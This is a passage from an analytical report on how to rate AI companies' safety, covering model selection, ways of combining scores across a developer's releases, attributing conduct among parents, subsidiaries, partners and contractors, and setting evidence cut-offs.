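The public model is a reasonable choice for rating current harms, because it is the one the public can use or misuse. The restricted model is better for rating risk assessment, which is about how carefully a company tests dangerous capabilities. A rater could use a different model for each domain, as long as it says so.

**Models used only inside the company.** FLI's indicator for dangerous-capability tests covers only models that companies release to others, because companies disclose too little about internal use. A rater usually can't score internal models, but it can score how the company handles them, such as whether outside testing finishes before staff start using a model widely. FLI's survey includes three questions on internal deployment. According to its summary, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal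 use, but FLI's evidence sheet for Meta records Meta's answer that it completed outside tests before broad internal deployment. If that entry is right, Meta did better than OpenAI on this point, and a score that ignored internal use would not reflect that.

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In July 2026 FLI found no published dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, and all three companies got an F for risk assessment. xAI, which by then had a system card for Grok 4.1, got a D-, although one reviewer said its assessment had "gaping holes".

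It makes sense for a poor card to score higher than a missing one, because otherwise a company would do better to publish nothing. However, an F for a missing card doesn't distinguish a company that ran no tests from one that kept its results private. Z.ai told FLI that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, while DeepSeek did not answer FLI's survey. Z.ai was more transparent, but its answer is worse news about testing than DeepSeek's silence. A rater that gives both companies an F should explain whether it is penalising a lack of testing or a lack of disclosure.

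A rater has three main ways to handle a missing card:

- It can leave the release out, which rewards the company for publishing nothing.
- It can use the card for an older version, which gives the company credit for testing that it may have stopped doing.
- It can give zero for documentation from the day of release, then restore credit when a card appears and record how late it was.

The last of these is the fairest, and it is close to what the law already requires in some places. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The zero should apply only to documentation, because outsiders can still test the model's behaviour, as they did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.80 out of 1 on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark.

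A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, whereas it can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI scheduled for the older GPT-4.1 nano in October 2026. Meta's flagship in FLI's July 2026 edition was Muse Spark, whose weights Meta keeps private, but people can still run Meta's earlier Llama 4 models, which FLI says have no safeguards against tampering. None of the four benchmark sets had results for Muse Spark, so Meta's D- for current harms rested on other evidence, such as a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Results for Llama 4 would have been a useful addition.

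Alibaba's high score shows the same problem. Its Qwen3.6 Max preview got 0.98 on HELM Safety, the best result of the eight companies with scores. Alibaba keeps the weights of its Max models private and releases those of other Qwen models, so a firm that downloads Qwen gets a different model from the one that scored 0.98. A sensible rule would keep an open-weight model in the rating until few people still use it, with download counts as a rough measure of use.

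### Five ways to combine releases

FLI and Wan et al. each score one flagship model per company. A rater could instead average the scores of all a company's releases, weight them by use, take the lowest, or report the share of releases that meet a minimum standard.

Suppose an invented developer, Fernhill, has four models in use. A rater has scored each one on FLI's grade scale.

| Fernhill's releases | Score | Share of use |
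|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.0 (B) | 25% |
| Small, cheap model | 2.0 (C) | 50% |
| Last year's open-weight model | 1.0 (D) | 20% |
| Experimental coding agent, no system card | 0 (F) | 5% |

Suppose also that this score is used for two of six equally weighted domains and that Fernhill gets 2.0 in each of the other four. Fernhill's overall score is then (2 × the model score + 8) ÷ 6.

| Rule | Calculation | Model score | Overall score |
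|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship only | 3.0 | 3.0 (B) | 2.33 (C+) |
| Average | (3 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 | 1.5 (D+) | 1.83 (C-) |
| Weighted by use | 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 | 1.95 (C-) | 1.98 (C-) |
| Worst release | 0 | 0 (F) | 1.33 (D+) |
| Share scoring at least a C | 2 of 4, or 50%, of the 4.0 maximum | 2.0 (C) | 2.00 (C) |

Each rule gives Fernhill a different letter for its models, from B to F, although its conduct is the same in every row. The overall score varies by a full point, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI (2.28) and Meta (1.32) in FLI's July 2026 edition. The effect on a real FLI grade would be smaller, because the current harms domain also includes evidence about the company.

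### What each rule rewards

**Flagship only** rewards a company for concentrating its safety work on one model. If Fernhill improved its cheap model from a C to a B, half of its use would become safer, but its score would not change. The rule is practical, though, because developers usually publish the most about their flagship and a rater can examine one model closely. The flagship is also often the most capable model, so it is a reasonable place to look for new dangers, as long as the rater doesn't overlook a stronger restricted model.

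**An average** gives Fernhill a reason to improve every model, but also a reason to release more models. If it released two minor variants of its flagship, each scoring 3.0, its average would rise from 1.5 to 2.0 without any model becoming safer. To prevent this, the rater would need a strict definition of a release, and could start from SB-53's category of a new or "substantially modified" model.

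**Weighting by use** directs effort to the models that most people rely on. A one-point improvement in the cheap model would raise Fernhill's score by 0.5, ten times as much as the same improvement in the coding agent. This suits everyday harms such as bad advice, but it poorly suits catastrophic risks, where a single user could do enormous damage with a rarely used model. Usage figures are also hard to get. Wan and colleagues found that usage was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and nobody can count every copy of an open-weight model.

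Scoring a company by its **worst release** gives Fernhill the strongest reason to fix or withdraw its coding agent. Withdrawing the agent would raise Fernhill's model score from 0 to 1.0, but would change nothing under the flagship rule. The worst-release rule also discourages experimental releases, which may be good or bad depending on the experiment. It is unfair to companies with many products, because each release gives the rater another chance to make a mistake. If a rater wrongly fails a sound model one time in ten, and its errors are independent, a company with one sound model has a 10% chance of an undeserved F. A company with four sound models has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴).

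**The share of releases that meet a minimum** rewards a developer for raising weak releases to the minimum, but not for improving them further. The result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. 75% of Fernhill's releases score at least a D, 50% score at least a C and only 25% score at least a B. The rule works best for questions with a clear yes or no answer, such as whether each release had a system card on its first day, which three of Fernhill's four did.

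No single rule handles everything well, but a rater can combine the rules' strengths without collecting much more evidence. It could base the headline grade on the flagship and publish beside it the share of releases that had a system card on day one and the score of the worst release it was able to assess. Fernhill's entry would then show a B for its flagship, day-one system cards for 75% of its releases and an F for its coding agent, so customers would know which product to avoid.

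## Deciding whose conduct counts as the company's

The Future of Life Institute lists several whistleblower cases as evidence about Google DeepMind. In one, a senior sales employee at Google UK told a London employment tribunal that Google had made her redundant after she reported a manager's misconduct. A judge dismissed her claims. Her complaint had nothing to do with AI, but the institute included the case because Google DeepMind is part of Google.

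A rater needs a company boundary, meaning a rule for which legal entities, partners and contractors count as part of the rated company. Without one, the rater's researchers decide case by case, and they may search more widely for one company's faults than for another's.

### Four ways to attribute conduct

Ownership or control is the easiest test to apply. Under it, a company is responsible for the conduct of every business it can direct, and company filings usually show which those are. A parent such as Google is responsible for a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind, but the subsidiary isn't responsible for its parent because it can't give the parent orders. The test misses influence without control, such as supplying another company with money, staff or technology.

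A brand test holds a company responsible for whatever carries its name. This suits customers, who know the name on the product and rarely know which subsidiary runs it. But a company can avoid responsibility for a business it buys by keeping that business's old name. The test is also unfair to developers of open-weight models, since anyone can modify a downloaded model and republish it under a similar name.

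Under a power test, a company is responsible for harm it could have prevented or stopped. Of the four tests, this one is closest to the purpose of a safety rating, which is to judge how companies use their power over risks. FLI's evidence on OpenAI includes a 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations as an imminent risk and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI only banned the account. OpenAI did not control the attacker, but if the reports are right, it had a warning it could have passed on.

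The power test has no obvious limit. A chipmaker, for example, could prevent most AI incidents by refusing to sell chips. A workable limit is to require a specific step that the company could have taken by itself, given what it knew at the time.

A contract test is based on what the company agreed to do. It is useful when two firms run a service together and have divided the work. But most of these contracts are private, and the stronger party can often use them to disclaim responsibility while keeping the power to prevent harm. A contract is therefore better evidence that a company had a duty than that it had none.

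### Affiliates and providers in law

The definition of "affiliate" in California's SB-53 seems to offer a ready-made company boundary. It covers any person or company "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. It doesn't specify what percentage of ownership counts as control. Alphabet, Google, Google DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo are affiliates of one another under this definition.

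California, however, uses the term "affiliates" to measure a developer's size. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators raised that threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

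The duties then fall on the developer. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Google's advertising revenue can thus make a Google AI subsidiary "large" without making the advertising business responsible for the subsidiary's framework. A rater who treated every affiliate as part of the company would go much further than California did and have to count Waymo's road accidents against Google DeepMind.

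Under the European Union's AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A company therefore cannot avoid the role by paying a contractor to build the model. SB-53 has a similar effect because it includes developers that "initiated" the training.

One product can have two providers under the European rules. OpenAI is the provider of its GPT models, and Microsoft is the provider of Copilot, an assistant it sells under its own name and built partly on those models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts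 a finished model with a little extra training, takes far less.

A rater that wants to grade military work has to write its own rule, because neither California's SB-53 nor the EU AI Act helps much. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB-53, notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

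### Precedents from emissions accounting and credit ratings

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions have a similar problem with part-owned factories and joint ventures. The *Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, a widely used reporting standard, lets them choose between two approaches. Under the equity-share approach, a company that owns 30% of a factory counts 30% of its emissions. Under the control approach, a company counts all emissions from operations it controls and none from other operations. Control can be financial, meaning the power to direct an operation's financial and operating policies for economic benefit, or operational, meaning full authority to introduce and carry out the operation's operating policies.

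The difference matters for Meta, which in 2025 bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. FLI lists a $500 million contract between Scale AI and the Pentagon among Meta's military engagements. Its evidence sheet describes Scale AI as "Meta-backed" and gives the full amount without mentioning the size of the stake. The equity-share approach would assign $245 million of the contract to Meta, and the control approach would assign nothing.

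Control is a better starting point for a safety rating than equity share. Equity shares are a reasonable way to divide emissions, which are measured in tonnes, but they work badly for conduct. According to court documents reported by *The New York Times* in 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic. If a rater added 14% of Anthropic's July 2026 score (2.66) to Google DeepMind's (2.01), the combined score would be (2.01 + 0.14 × 2.66) ÷ 1.14, or 2.09. Google would gain 0.08 points from its investment in a better-rated competitor, without any of its own models becoming safer.

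The emissions standard also requires a company to apply its chosen approach consistently to all its operations. Otherwise a company could count its clean factories by control and its dirty ones by equity share. A rater should likewise apply one approach to all the companies it rates.

Credit agencies have to decide how far a parent's strength should help a subsidiary that borrows money. S&P Global Ratings first identifies the members of a group and assesses the group's overall creditworthiness. It then places each subsidiary in one of five classes according to how important it is to the group:

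- A core subsidiary normally gets the same credit standing as the group.
- A highly strategic subsidiary normally gets one notch less.
- The next two classes start from the subsidiary's own credit standing and can gain up to three notches and one notch respectively, but normally remain below the group.
- A nonstrategic subsidiary gets no benefit from the group.

A safety rater could follow S&P in assessing the group and the subsidiary separately and then explaining how they are linked. It can't copy the whole method, because S&P is estimating whether a parent would rescue a subsidiary, and money can move between them quickly. But a parent's safety team affects a subsidiary's models only if it works on them, so the rater needs evidence that it does.

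### Parents and subsidiaries

When FLI grades Google DeepMind, it counts much of Google's conduct, including lawsuits over Google's Gemini chatbot, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government and Google's lobbying on AI laws. FLI's reviewers complained that the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, differ from Google's political conduct.

There are good reasons to count Google's conduct when rating Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, and the evidence on its whistleblowing channels comes from Google's code of conduct and survey answers. A rater who gives credit for Google's policy should also count how Google treats people who use it. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework also named a Google compliance council among the bodies that could approve its plans for responding to dangerous capabilities.

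Under the control test, a subsidiary is not responsible for its parent's conduct. Google DeepMind, for example, could not have changed how Google UK's sales department handled a complaint. The simplest solution is to rate Google, as Stanford's transparency index does, and use Google DeepMind's work as evidence. A rater who prefers to rate Google DeepMind should include only decisions that it made or could have changed. Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance would probably qualify, because Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the post explaining the new position.

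FLI credits Alibaba Cloud with a two-layered safety strategy that involves both its Qwen team and Alibaba's security team. It also counts against Alibaba Cloud that in November 2021 its parent, Alibaba, dismissed an employee of its neighbourhood retail business who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. FLI is at least consistent here, since it draws on the parent for both credit and blame.

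The choice could affect the ranking. If the reviewers had ignored the 2021 case and therefore raised Alibaba Cloud's governance grade from D- to D, its overall score would have risen by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 0.05, from 0.87 to 0.92. That would have moved it past Z.ai's 0.88 into fifth place. But a rater applying the rule consistently would also ignore the parent's security team. If that lowered the safety frameworks grade from D- to F, Alibaba Cloud would lose about 0.12 and stay in sixth place with 0.80.

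xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX confirmed that it had acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the business "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)", but FLI still grades it as xAI.

Between the two deals, in January 2026, X users used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks. X's safety account blamed users at first, then announced on 15 January that the Grok account on X would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

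The control, brand and power tests all assign the making and spreading of the images to xAI, which owned the chatbot, the app and the social network. If the rater had treated X as a separate company, X could have blamed Grok for making the images and xAI could have blamed X for spreading them. SpaceX did not own xAI in January, so it is responsible only for what happened from 2 February, including any weak safeguards it left in place.

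FLI counts the parent company's conduct when it rates Alibaba Cloud but not when it rates xAI. Alibaba Cloud's military entry includes a satellite-navigation venture that Alibaba co-founded in 2015 with Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company. xAI's entry covers xAI's own government contracts but none of SpaceX's launches for the US military. The venture and the launches are both weak evidence about AI safety, so a consistent rater would leave both out.

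Even when a rater has identified the right company, the conduct it counts may not involve the company's AI products. FLI's indicator for major incidents covers harm involving a company's AI products, but its entry for Meta includes the $375 million penalty in New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. Meta had asked the court to exclude any mention of AI chatbots from the trial. The verdict is relevant to whether Meta is a responsible company, but it is weak evidence about its AI models. Anthropic has no social network that could lead to a similar verdict. A rater should therefore limit what it counts by subject as well as by ownership, and include conduct outside AI only in indicators about the company as a whole.

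### Partners, customers and contractors

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and runs its own content filters there. It also has its own safety framework, one of the twelve that SaferAI graded.

An Azure customer who reads that grade learns about Microsoft's commitments, but OpenAI trained and tested the model under a different framework, and the customer needs to know about both. It makes sense to count the model's training and testing towards OpenAI's grade, and the hosting, filters and customer checks towards Microsoft's. If a fault in the model gets past a weak filter, each company should answer for its part.

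FLI selects companies mainly by the capability of their own models, using a public leaderboard from 11 April 2026. It therefore grades OpenAI but not Microsoft, although Microsoft sells access to some of the most capable models.

In 2024 a mother sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She argued that Google was a "co-creator" of the chatbot because it had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology. Former Google employees had founded Character.AI, and Google later hired them back. The companies settled the suit and four similar ones in 2026.

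Google says that Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models, so the control and brand tests would not attribute Character.AI's conduct to Google. The power test depends on how much influence Google had over Character.AI, which the settlement did not resolve. FLI's reviewers nevertheless cited the lawsuits when explaining Google DeepMind's grade for current harms. They were right to look beyond ownership, since a company can gain much of another's staff and technology without buying it. But a settled allegation of shared responsibility should weigh less in a grade than a harm involving Gemini, which Google plainly runs.

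Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company. On 28 February 2026 a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 175 people. *The Washington Post* reported that Claude, as part of a military system, may have been involved in the targeting. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military was still investigating when FLI collected its evidence. FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

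The case against counting the strike as Anthropic's conduct is strong. The military chose the target, and nobody has publicly established what Claude contributed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision. Two days before the strike, he had refused a Pentagon demand for a contract allowing any lawful use, insisting on bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

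But Anthropic chose to sell to these agencies and made versions of Claude for them that refuse less often when handling classified material. Not knowing how a customer uses a model is only a partial defence, because a company can decide not to sell where it can't monitor use. A fair rater would count Anthropic's choice of customers, its ability to check compliance and its contract terms, which could earn credit as well as blame. The rater would leave out the strike itself until an investigation establishes Claude's role.

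Raters must apply the same rule to the other companies. FLI says its reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral have also pursued defence partnerships. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, accepted that Mistral was responsible for choosing its customers but argued that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". If a rater accepted that argument, a company could improve its grade by asking its customers fewer questions.

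**Customers who modify a model.** Mistral has a better argument about its open-weight models. It told Axios, for the article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its business customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need.

Mistral cannot recall a downloaded model, but it controls what it releases. Before publishing the weights, it can test the model and check how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The rater should therefore count testing and the decision to release as Mistral's conduct, and treat a customer's later changes as the customer's conduct unless Mistral could have foreseen the harm. The European rules support this approach, because a customer who makes only light changes does not become the model's provider.

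**Outside testers.** In 2026 Meta and Google linked incidents during tests of their models to Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers. Irregular is independent, so the control test would exclude its conduct from both companies' grades. But a developer decides which tester to hire, what access to give it and what precautions to demand. Company ratings also give developers credit for having outsiders test their models, so it would be odd to exclude failures during those tests from their grades.

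When two developers have incidents in tests involving the same contractor, the rater should count each developer's supervision of its test and separately record the shared contractor. Otherwise readers may take the incidents as independent evidence that both companies are careless, when one mistake by the contractor may explain both. FLI's survey already has questions about financial and governance ties between developers and outside testers, which FLI uses to judge the testers' independence. FLI could add a question about who is responsible for containing the model during a test.

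### Acquisitions

A rater needs to decide when a buyer becomes responsible for the conduct of a company it has bought. The best date is the one on which the buyer gains control, usually when the deal closes. Accounting rules use the same date for adding the new business to the buyer's accounts. The announcement is too early, because the deal may fail and the buyer can't yet give orders. Waiting until the two companies have fully merged their operations is too late, because the buyer decides how long that takes.

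New owners need time to change policies. US securities regulators let a company leave a newly acquired business out of its yearly assessment of financial controls for up to one year. A safety rater could give the buyer a similar period to extend its framework to the new business, but should count any incidents there immediately.

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer from the previous section, has a security breach on 10 February. A larger company completes its purchase of Fernhill on 1 March, learns of the breach that day and fixes it on 1 May. The evidence cut-off is 3 June. Fernhill is responsible for the breach, and the buyer for taking two months to fix it.

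A developer's old grade should carry over after an acquisition if the same unit goes on developing the same models under the same framework, even if its name changes. xAI fell from a D to an F between FLI's last two editions. If FLI had opened a new entry for SpaceXAI, that entry would presumably have shown "N/A" for the previous grade, as Mistral's did when it joined the index, and would not have shown the fall. The buyer should not inherit the grade, because it had no control over the unit's earlier conduct. SpaceX, for example, could not have affected xAI's score before February. If the buyer dissolves the unit and moves its staff elsewhere, the rater should close the entry and keep the old grade in its archive.

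The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, and had promised to leave it open. From the day the deal closes, raters should hold Nvidia responsible for how Hugging Face screens and removes models, but not for everything people do with those models. Otherwise, Nvidia's grade would reflect the faults of every developer that uses the site.

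SaferAI's published score for Nvidia would not change on that day, because it applies to a framework Nvidia wrote before the purchase. SaferAI could mark the score as predating the deal until Nvidia publishes a new version of the framework or confirms that the old one covers Hugging Face. Under SB-53, if Hugging Face trained a model above the computation threshold, Nvidia's revenue would also make it a large frontier developer, even if its own revenue was small.

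Raters should put a promise made during an acquisition on the buyer's record. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. By May 2026 the Pentagon had reached a deal to use Gemini, which Google DeepMind develops, on classified networks. A rater who had recorded only DeepMind's own policies in 2014 could easily have missed the change. For the same reason, raters need to check Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open for every edition of an assessment.

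### Counting an incident twice, or not at all

An incident can count twice within one company's grade. The Minab strike appears under two of the nine indicators in FLI's current harms domain, major safety incidents and military use of AI. Since the reviewers choose their own weights, readers cannot tell whether the strike counted once or twice. A rater can avoid double counting by giving each incident an ID number and stating which indicator it counts towards. The rater can still mention the incident under other indicators without scoring it again.

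The same incident can count against two companies. If FLI added Character.AI to its index and kept counting the lawsuits over deaths linked to its chatbots against Google DeepMind, the same deaths would lower both companies' grades. That is fair if each company could have prevented them, but adding up the companies' incident lists to get an industry total would count those deaths twice.

If a filter that Microsoft runs on an OpenAI model fails, a rater using the control test would assign the failure to Microsoft. FLI doesn't rate Microsoft, so the incident wouldn't count in any of its ratings.

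These errors can offset each other in the total. Suppose that of ten incidents in a year, five involve one rated company each, two involve two rated companies each, and three involve only unrated companies. The rated companies' lists contain 5 + (2 × 2), or nine entries, which is close to the true total of ten, but they cover only seven of the incidents.

Safety raters could adapt the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's approach to attribute an incident to more than one company without double counting it in industry totals. The protocol separates a company's direct emissions (scope 1) from the emissions caused by generating the electricity it buys (scope 2). The same tonne of carbon dioxide can be in a power company's scope 1 and its customer's scope 2, but the protocol defines the scopes so that two companies do not count it in the same one. A safety rater could likewise mark an incident as direct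 for the company that ran the system and linked for any other company that could have prevented it. Each company's page would show its direct and linked incidents separately, while industry totals would use a single register of incidents, including those at unrated companies.

### How the tests decide each case

The table below applies the four tests to the cases in this section. "Yes" means the conduct counts towards the company in the first column.

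| Conduct and rated company | Control | Brand | Power to prevent or fix | Contract | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google UK's treatment of a whistleblower: Google DeepMind | No | Yes | No | No | Count for Google |
| Google's deal with the Pentagon: Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Partly | No | Count for Google, and count only its own leaders' part for Google DeepMind |
| Character.AI lawsuits: Google | No | No | Disputed | Terms private | List as linked, with less weight |
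| Work of Alibaba's security team: Alibaba Cloud | No | Yes | Yes, if it protects Qwen | Terms private | Credit only work on Qwen |
| Grok images on X, January 2026: xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Count in full |
| The same images: SpaceX | No | No | No | No | Count only its response from 2 February |
| Scale AI's Pentagon contract: Meta | No, or 49% by equity share | No | No evidence | No | Leave out, and disclose the stake |
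| Failure of Microsoft's filter on an OpenAI model: OpenAI | No | Yes | Partly | Depends on terms | Direct for Microsoft, linked for OpenAI if its model was also at fault |
| Military use of Claude: Anthropic | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the limits it set | Count sales decisions, terms and checks |
| A customer's modified model: Mistral | No | If it keeps the name | Only before release | No | Count testing and the decision to release |
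| Incidents in an outside tester's work: Meta and Google | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on terms | Count each developer's supervision |
| Hugging Face's screening of models: Nvidia | Yes, from closing | No, if it keeps its name | Yes, from closing | No | Count from closing |

The tests all give the same answer only for Grok, where one company owned everything involved, and for SpaceX, which had not yet bought that company. The control and brand tests give different answers whenever a rating names a subsidiary but includes its parent's conduct, and rating the parent instead removes most of these differences. The control and power tests differ on customers, partners and testers, because a company can often prevent harm by a business it doesn't own. The power and contract tests can differ when a company can still prevent harm but has signed a contract that removes its duty to do so.

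For most raters, control is the best default because outsiders can check it. Raters can then use the power test to add conduct by partners, customers and contractors, provided they name the step the company should have taken. Brand helps readers find the right entry but is a poor reason to blame a company. A contract can show that a company accepted a duty, but raters should not let a company use a contract to escape a duty that comes from its power over the product.

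## Setting the evidence cut-off and measuring staleness

The latest known version of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026, one day after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its most recent grades. FLI had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its C+ for Anthropic is based on an older version, which readers can't tell from the grade alone.

A rater needs an evidence cut-off because reviewers cannot grade a file that keeps changing. All the companies in an edition should also have the same cut-off. If a researcher finished Anthropic's file in April and Meta's in June, Meta would have two extra months to publish a better policy or have an accident, and the two grades would describe different periods.

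One edition can still end up with several cut-offs. FLI chose its companies from a leaderboard more than seven weeks before it closed its evidence. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at that point, but FLI kept it in the index for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment. A rater who applied the leaderboard strictly would have dropped DeepSeek weeks before it released its new flagship, V4.

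Companies sometimes publish a policy before it takes effect. For example, Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes a revised usage policy that Anthropic announced before its start date of 12 November 2026. A rater whose cut-off falls between the announcement and the start date should grade the policy in force and mention the new one, since the company can still revise or withdraw it.

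Companies also disclose some events long after they happen. Anthropic's (2026) list of its framework's versions includes an October 2024 admission that the company had finished a round of model tests three days after its own deadline. A rating with a cut-off in September 2024 would have missed the lapse, even though it had already happened. The fairest rule is to count evidence from the day it becomes public and record the date of the event beside it, so that readers of the next edition don't mistake an old lapse for a new one.

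### Publication lag

FLI's July edition had a publication lag of 34 days, from 3 June to 7 July. In that time the experts did their grading and FLI finished the report. A shorter lag would leave reviewers less time to read and FLI less time to catch mistakes.

FLI's introduction could mislead readers about what the grades cover. It describes the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June and the US Commerce Department's order suspending it within days. Both came after the experts had received their evidence, but a reader could reasonably assume the suspension affected Anthropic's grade. FLI could prevent this by putting later events under their own heading, with a note that no reviewer considered them.

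When Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks for SaferAI, they took a different approach. If a company revised its framework during the assessment, they rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. This is practical for twelve short documents, but would be much harder for FLI's evidence on 37 indicators. Rescoring also has to stop at some point. Their March 2026 paper still scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company had replaced the month before. They note this in a footnote, but anyone who copies the score without the footnote will be reporting on a withdrawn policy.

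Anthropic faces the same problem in its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and how well it has contained them. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a report to describe the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says it can be more thorough if it doesn't have to include very recent changes at short notice. FLI's 34 days is only slightly longer, although FLI covers nine companies and has no access to their internal records. A lag of about a month therefore seems reasonable for a panel review, and a rater who takes several months should explain why.

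### Documents, models and conduct

The evidence behind a grade goes out of date in different ways. A document does so all at once, when a new version takes effect, and a rater can usually find that date on the company's website.

A model goes out of date gradually. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 will always describe that model, and customers may keep using the model after a successor appears, but it will no longer represent Anthropic's newest work. A successor can appear before a rating comes out. FLI's December 2025 edition, for example, came out after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and Google DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro, and it appears to have graded neither. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days after the July 2026 edition came out.

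A company's conduct record becomes incomplete as new events occur, but it doesn't expire in the same way, because nothing can replace a past incident. The meaning of old events, such as the Minab school strike, can also change when an investigation or court case ends. Counting new versions or models won't show how incomplete the record is, so a rater has to list the events.

### Revisions since 2023

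Anthropic's framework is easy to track. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the changes in a log, which now covers nine versions.

| Version | In effect from | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | More flexible tests and safeguards; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; full testing every six months instead of every three |
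| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Divided the AI research threshold into two levels; added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Clearer AI research threshold; clearer statement that Anthropic may pause at any time |
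| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it consults on policy changes, more say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Revised the AI research threshold again; introduced coverage dates; gave fewer staff the full Risk Reports |

The first four versions of Anthropic's policy appeared over 603 days and the last five over 134. Version 3.4 is the latest on record, though Anthropic may have revised the policy since July.

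Other developers have revised their frameworks too. In July 2026 FLI reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the US and the EU. Its key findings don't date these revisions, but its notes on individual companies describe some of them:

- Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company.
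- Meta published more detail on how it identifies risks and imagines attacks.
- xAI released its final framework in August 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues.

Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment. A rater can't force a company to keep a log, but it can save a dated copy of every framework each month. If the May and June copies differ, the rater can see what the company changed and knows the date of the change to within a month.

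### How the ratings line up with the revisions

Anthropic did not revise its framework between FLI's July and December 2025 editions, and the version in force in December lasted until late February 2026. Anthropic then put four new versions into effect before FLI's cut-off of 3 June 2026, the last of which, 3.3, took effect eight days before the cut-off. FLI's recommendations to Anthropic mention only version 3.0, which made the biggest changes, so they don't show whether the reviewers had also read version 3.3.

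A half-year gap between editions thus covered no revisions in one case and four in the next, which matters when a rater decides how often to publish.

A company that knows the cut-off in advance could strengthen its framework just before that date and weaken it afterwards. The dates alone don't suggest that Anthropic did this. Version 3.4 tightened one rule by requiring the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report, and loosened another by letting it show the complete report to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. To discourage companies from timing revisions around the cut-off, a rater could compare the framework in force at each cut-off with the one in force on publication day and publish any differences.

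### Events after 3 June 2026

Events that FLI's reviewers would probably have wanted to consider, but could not, include the following:

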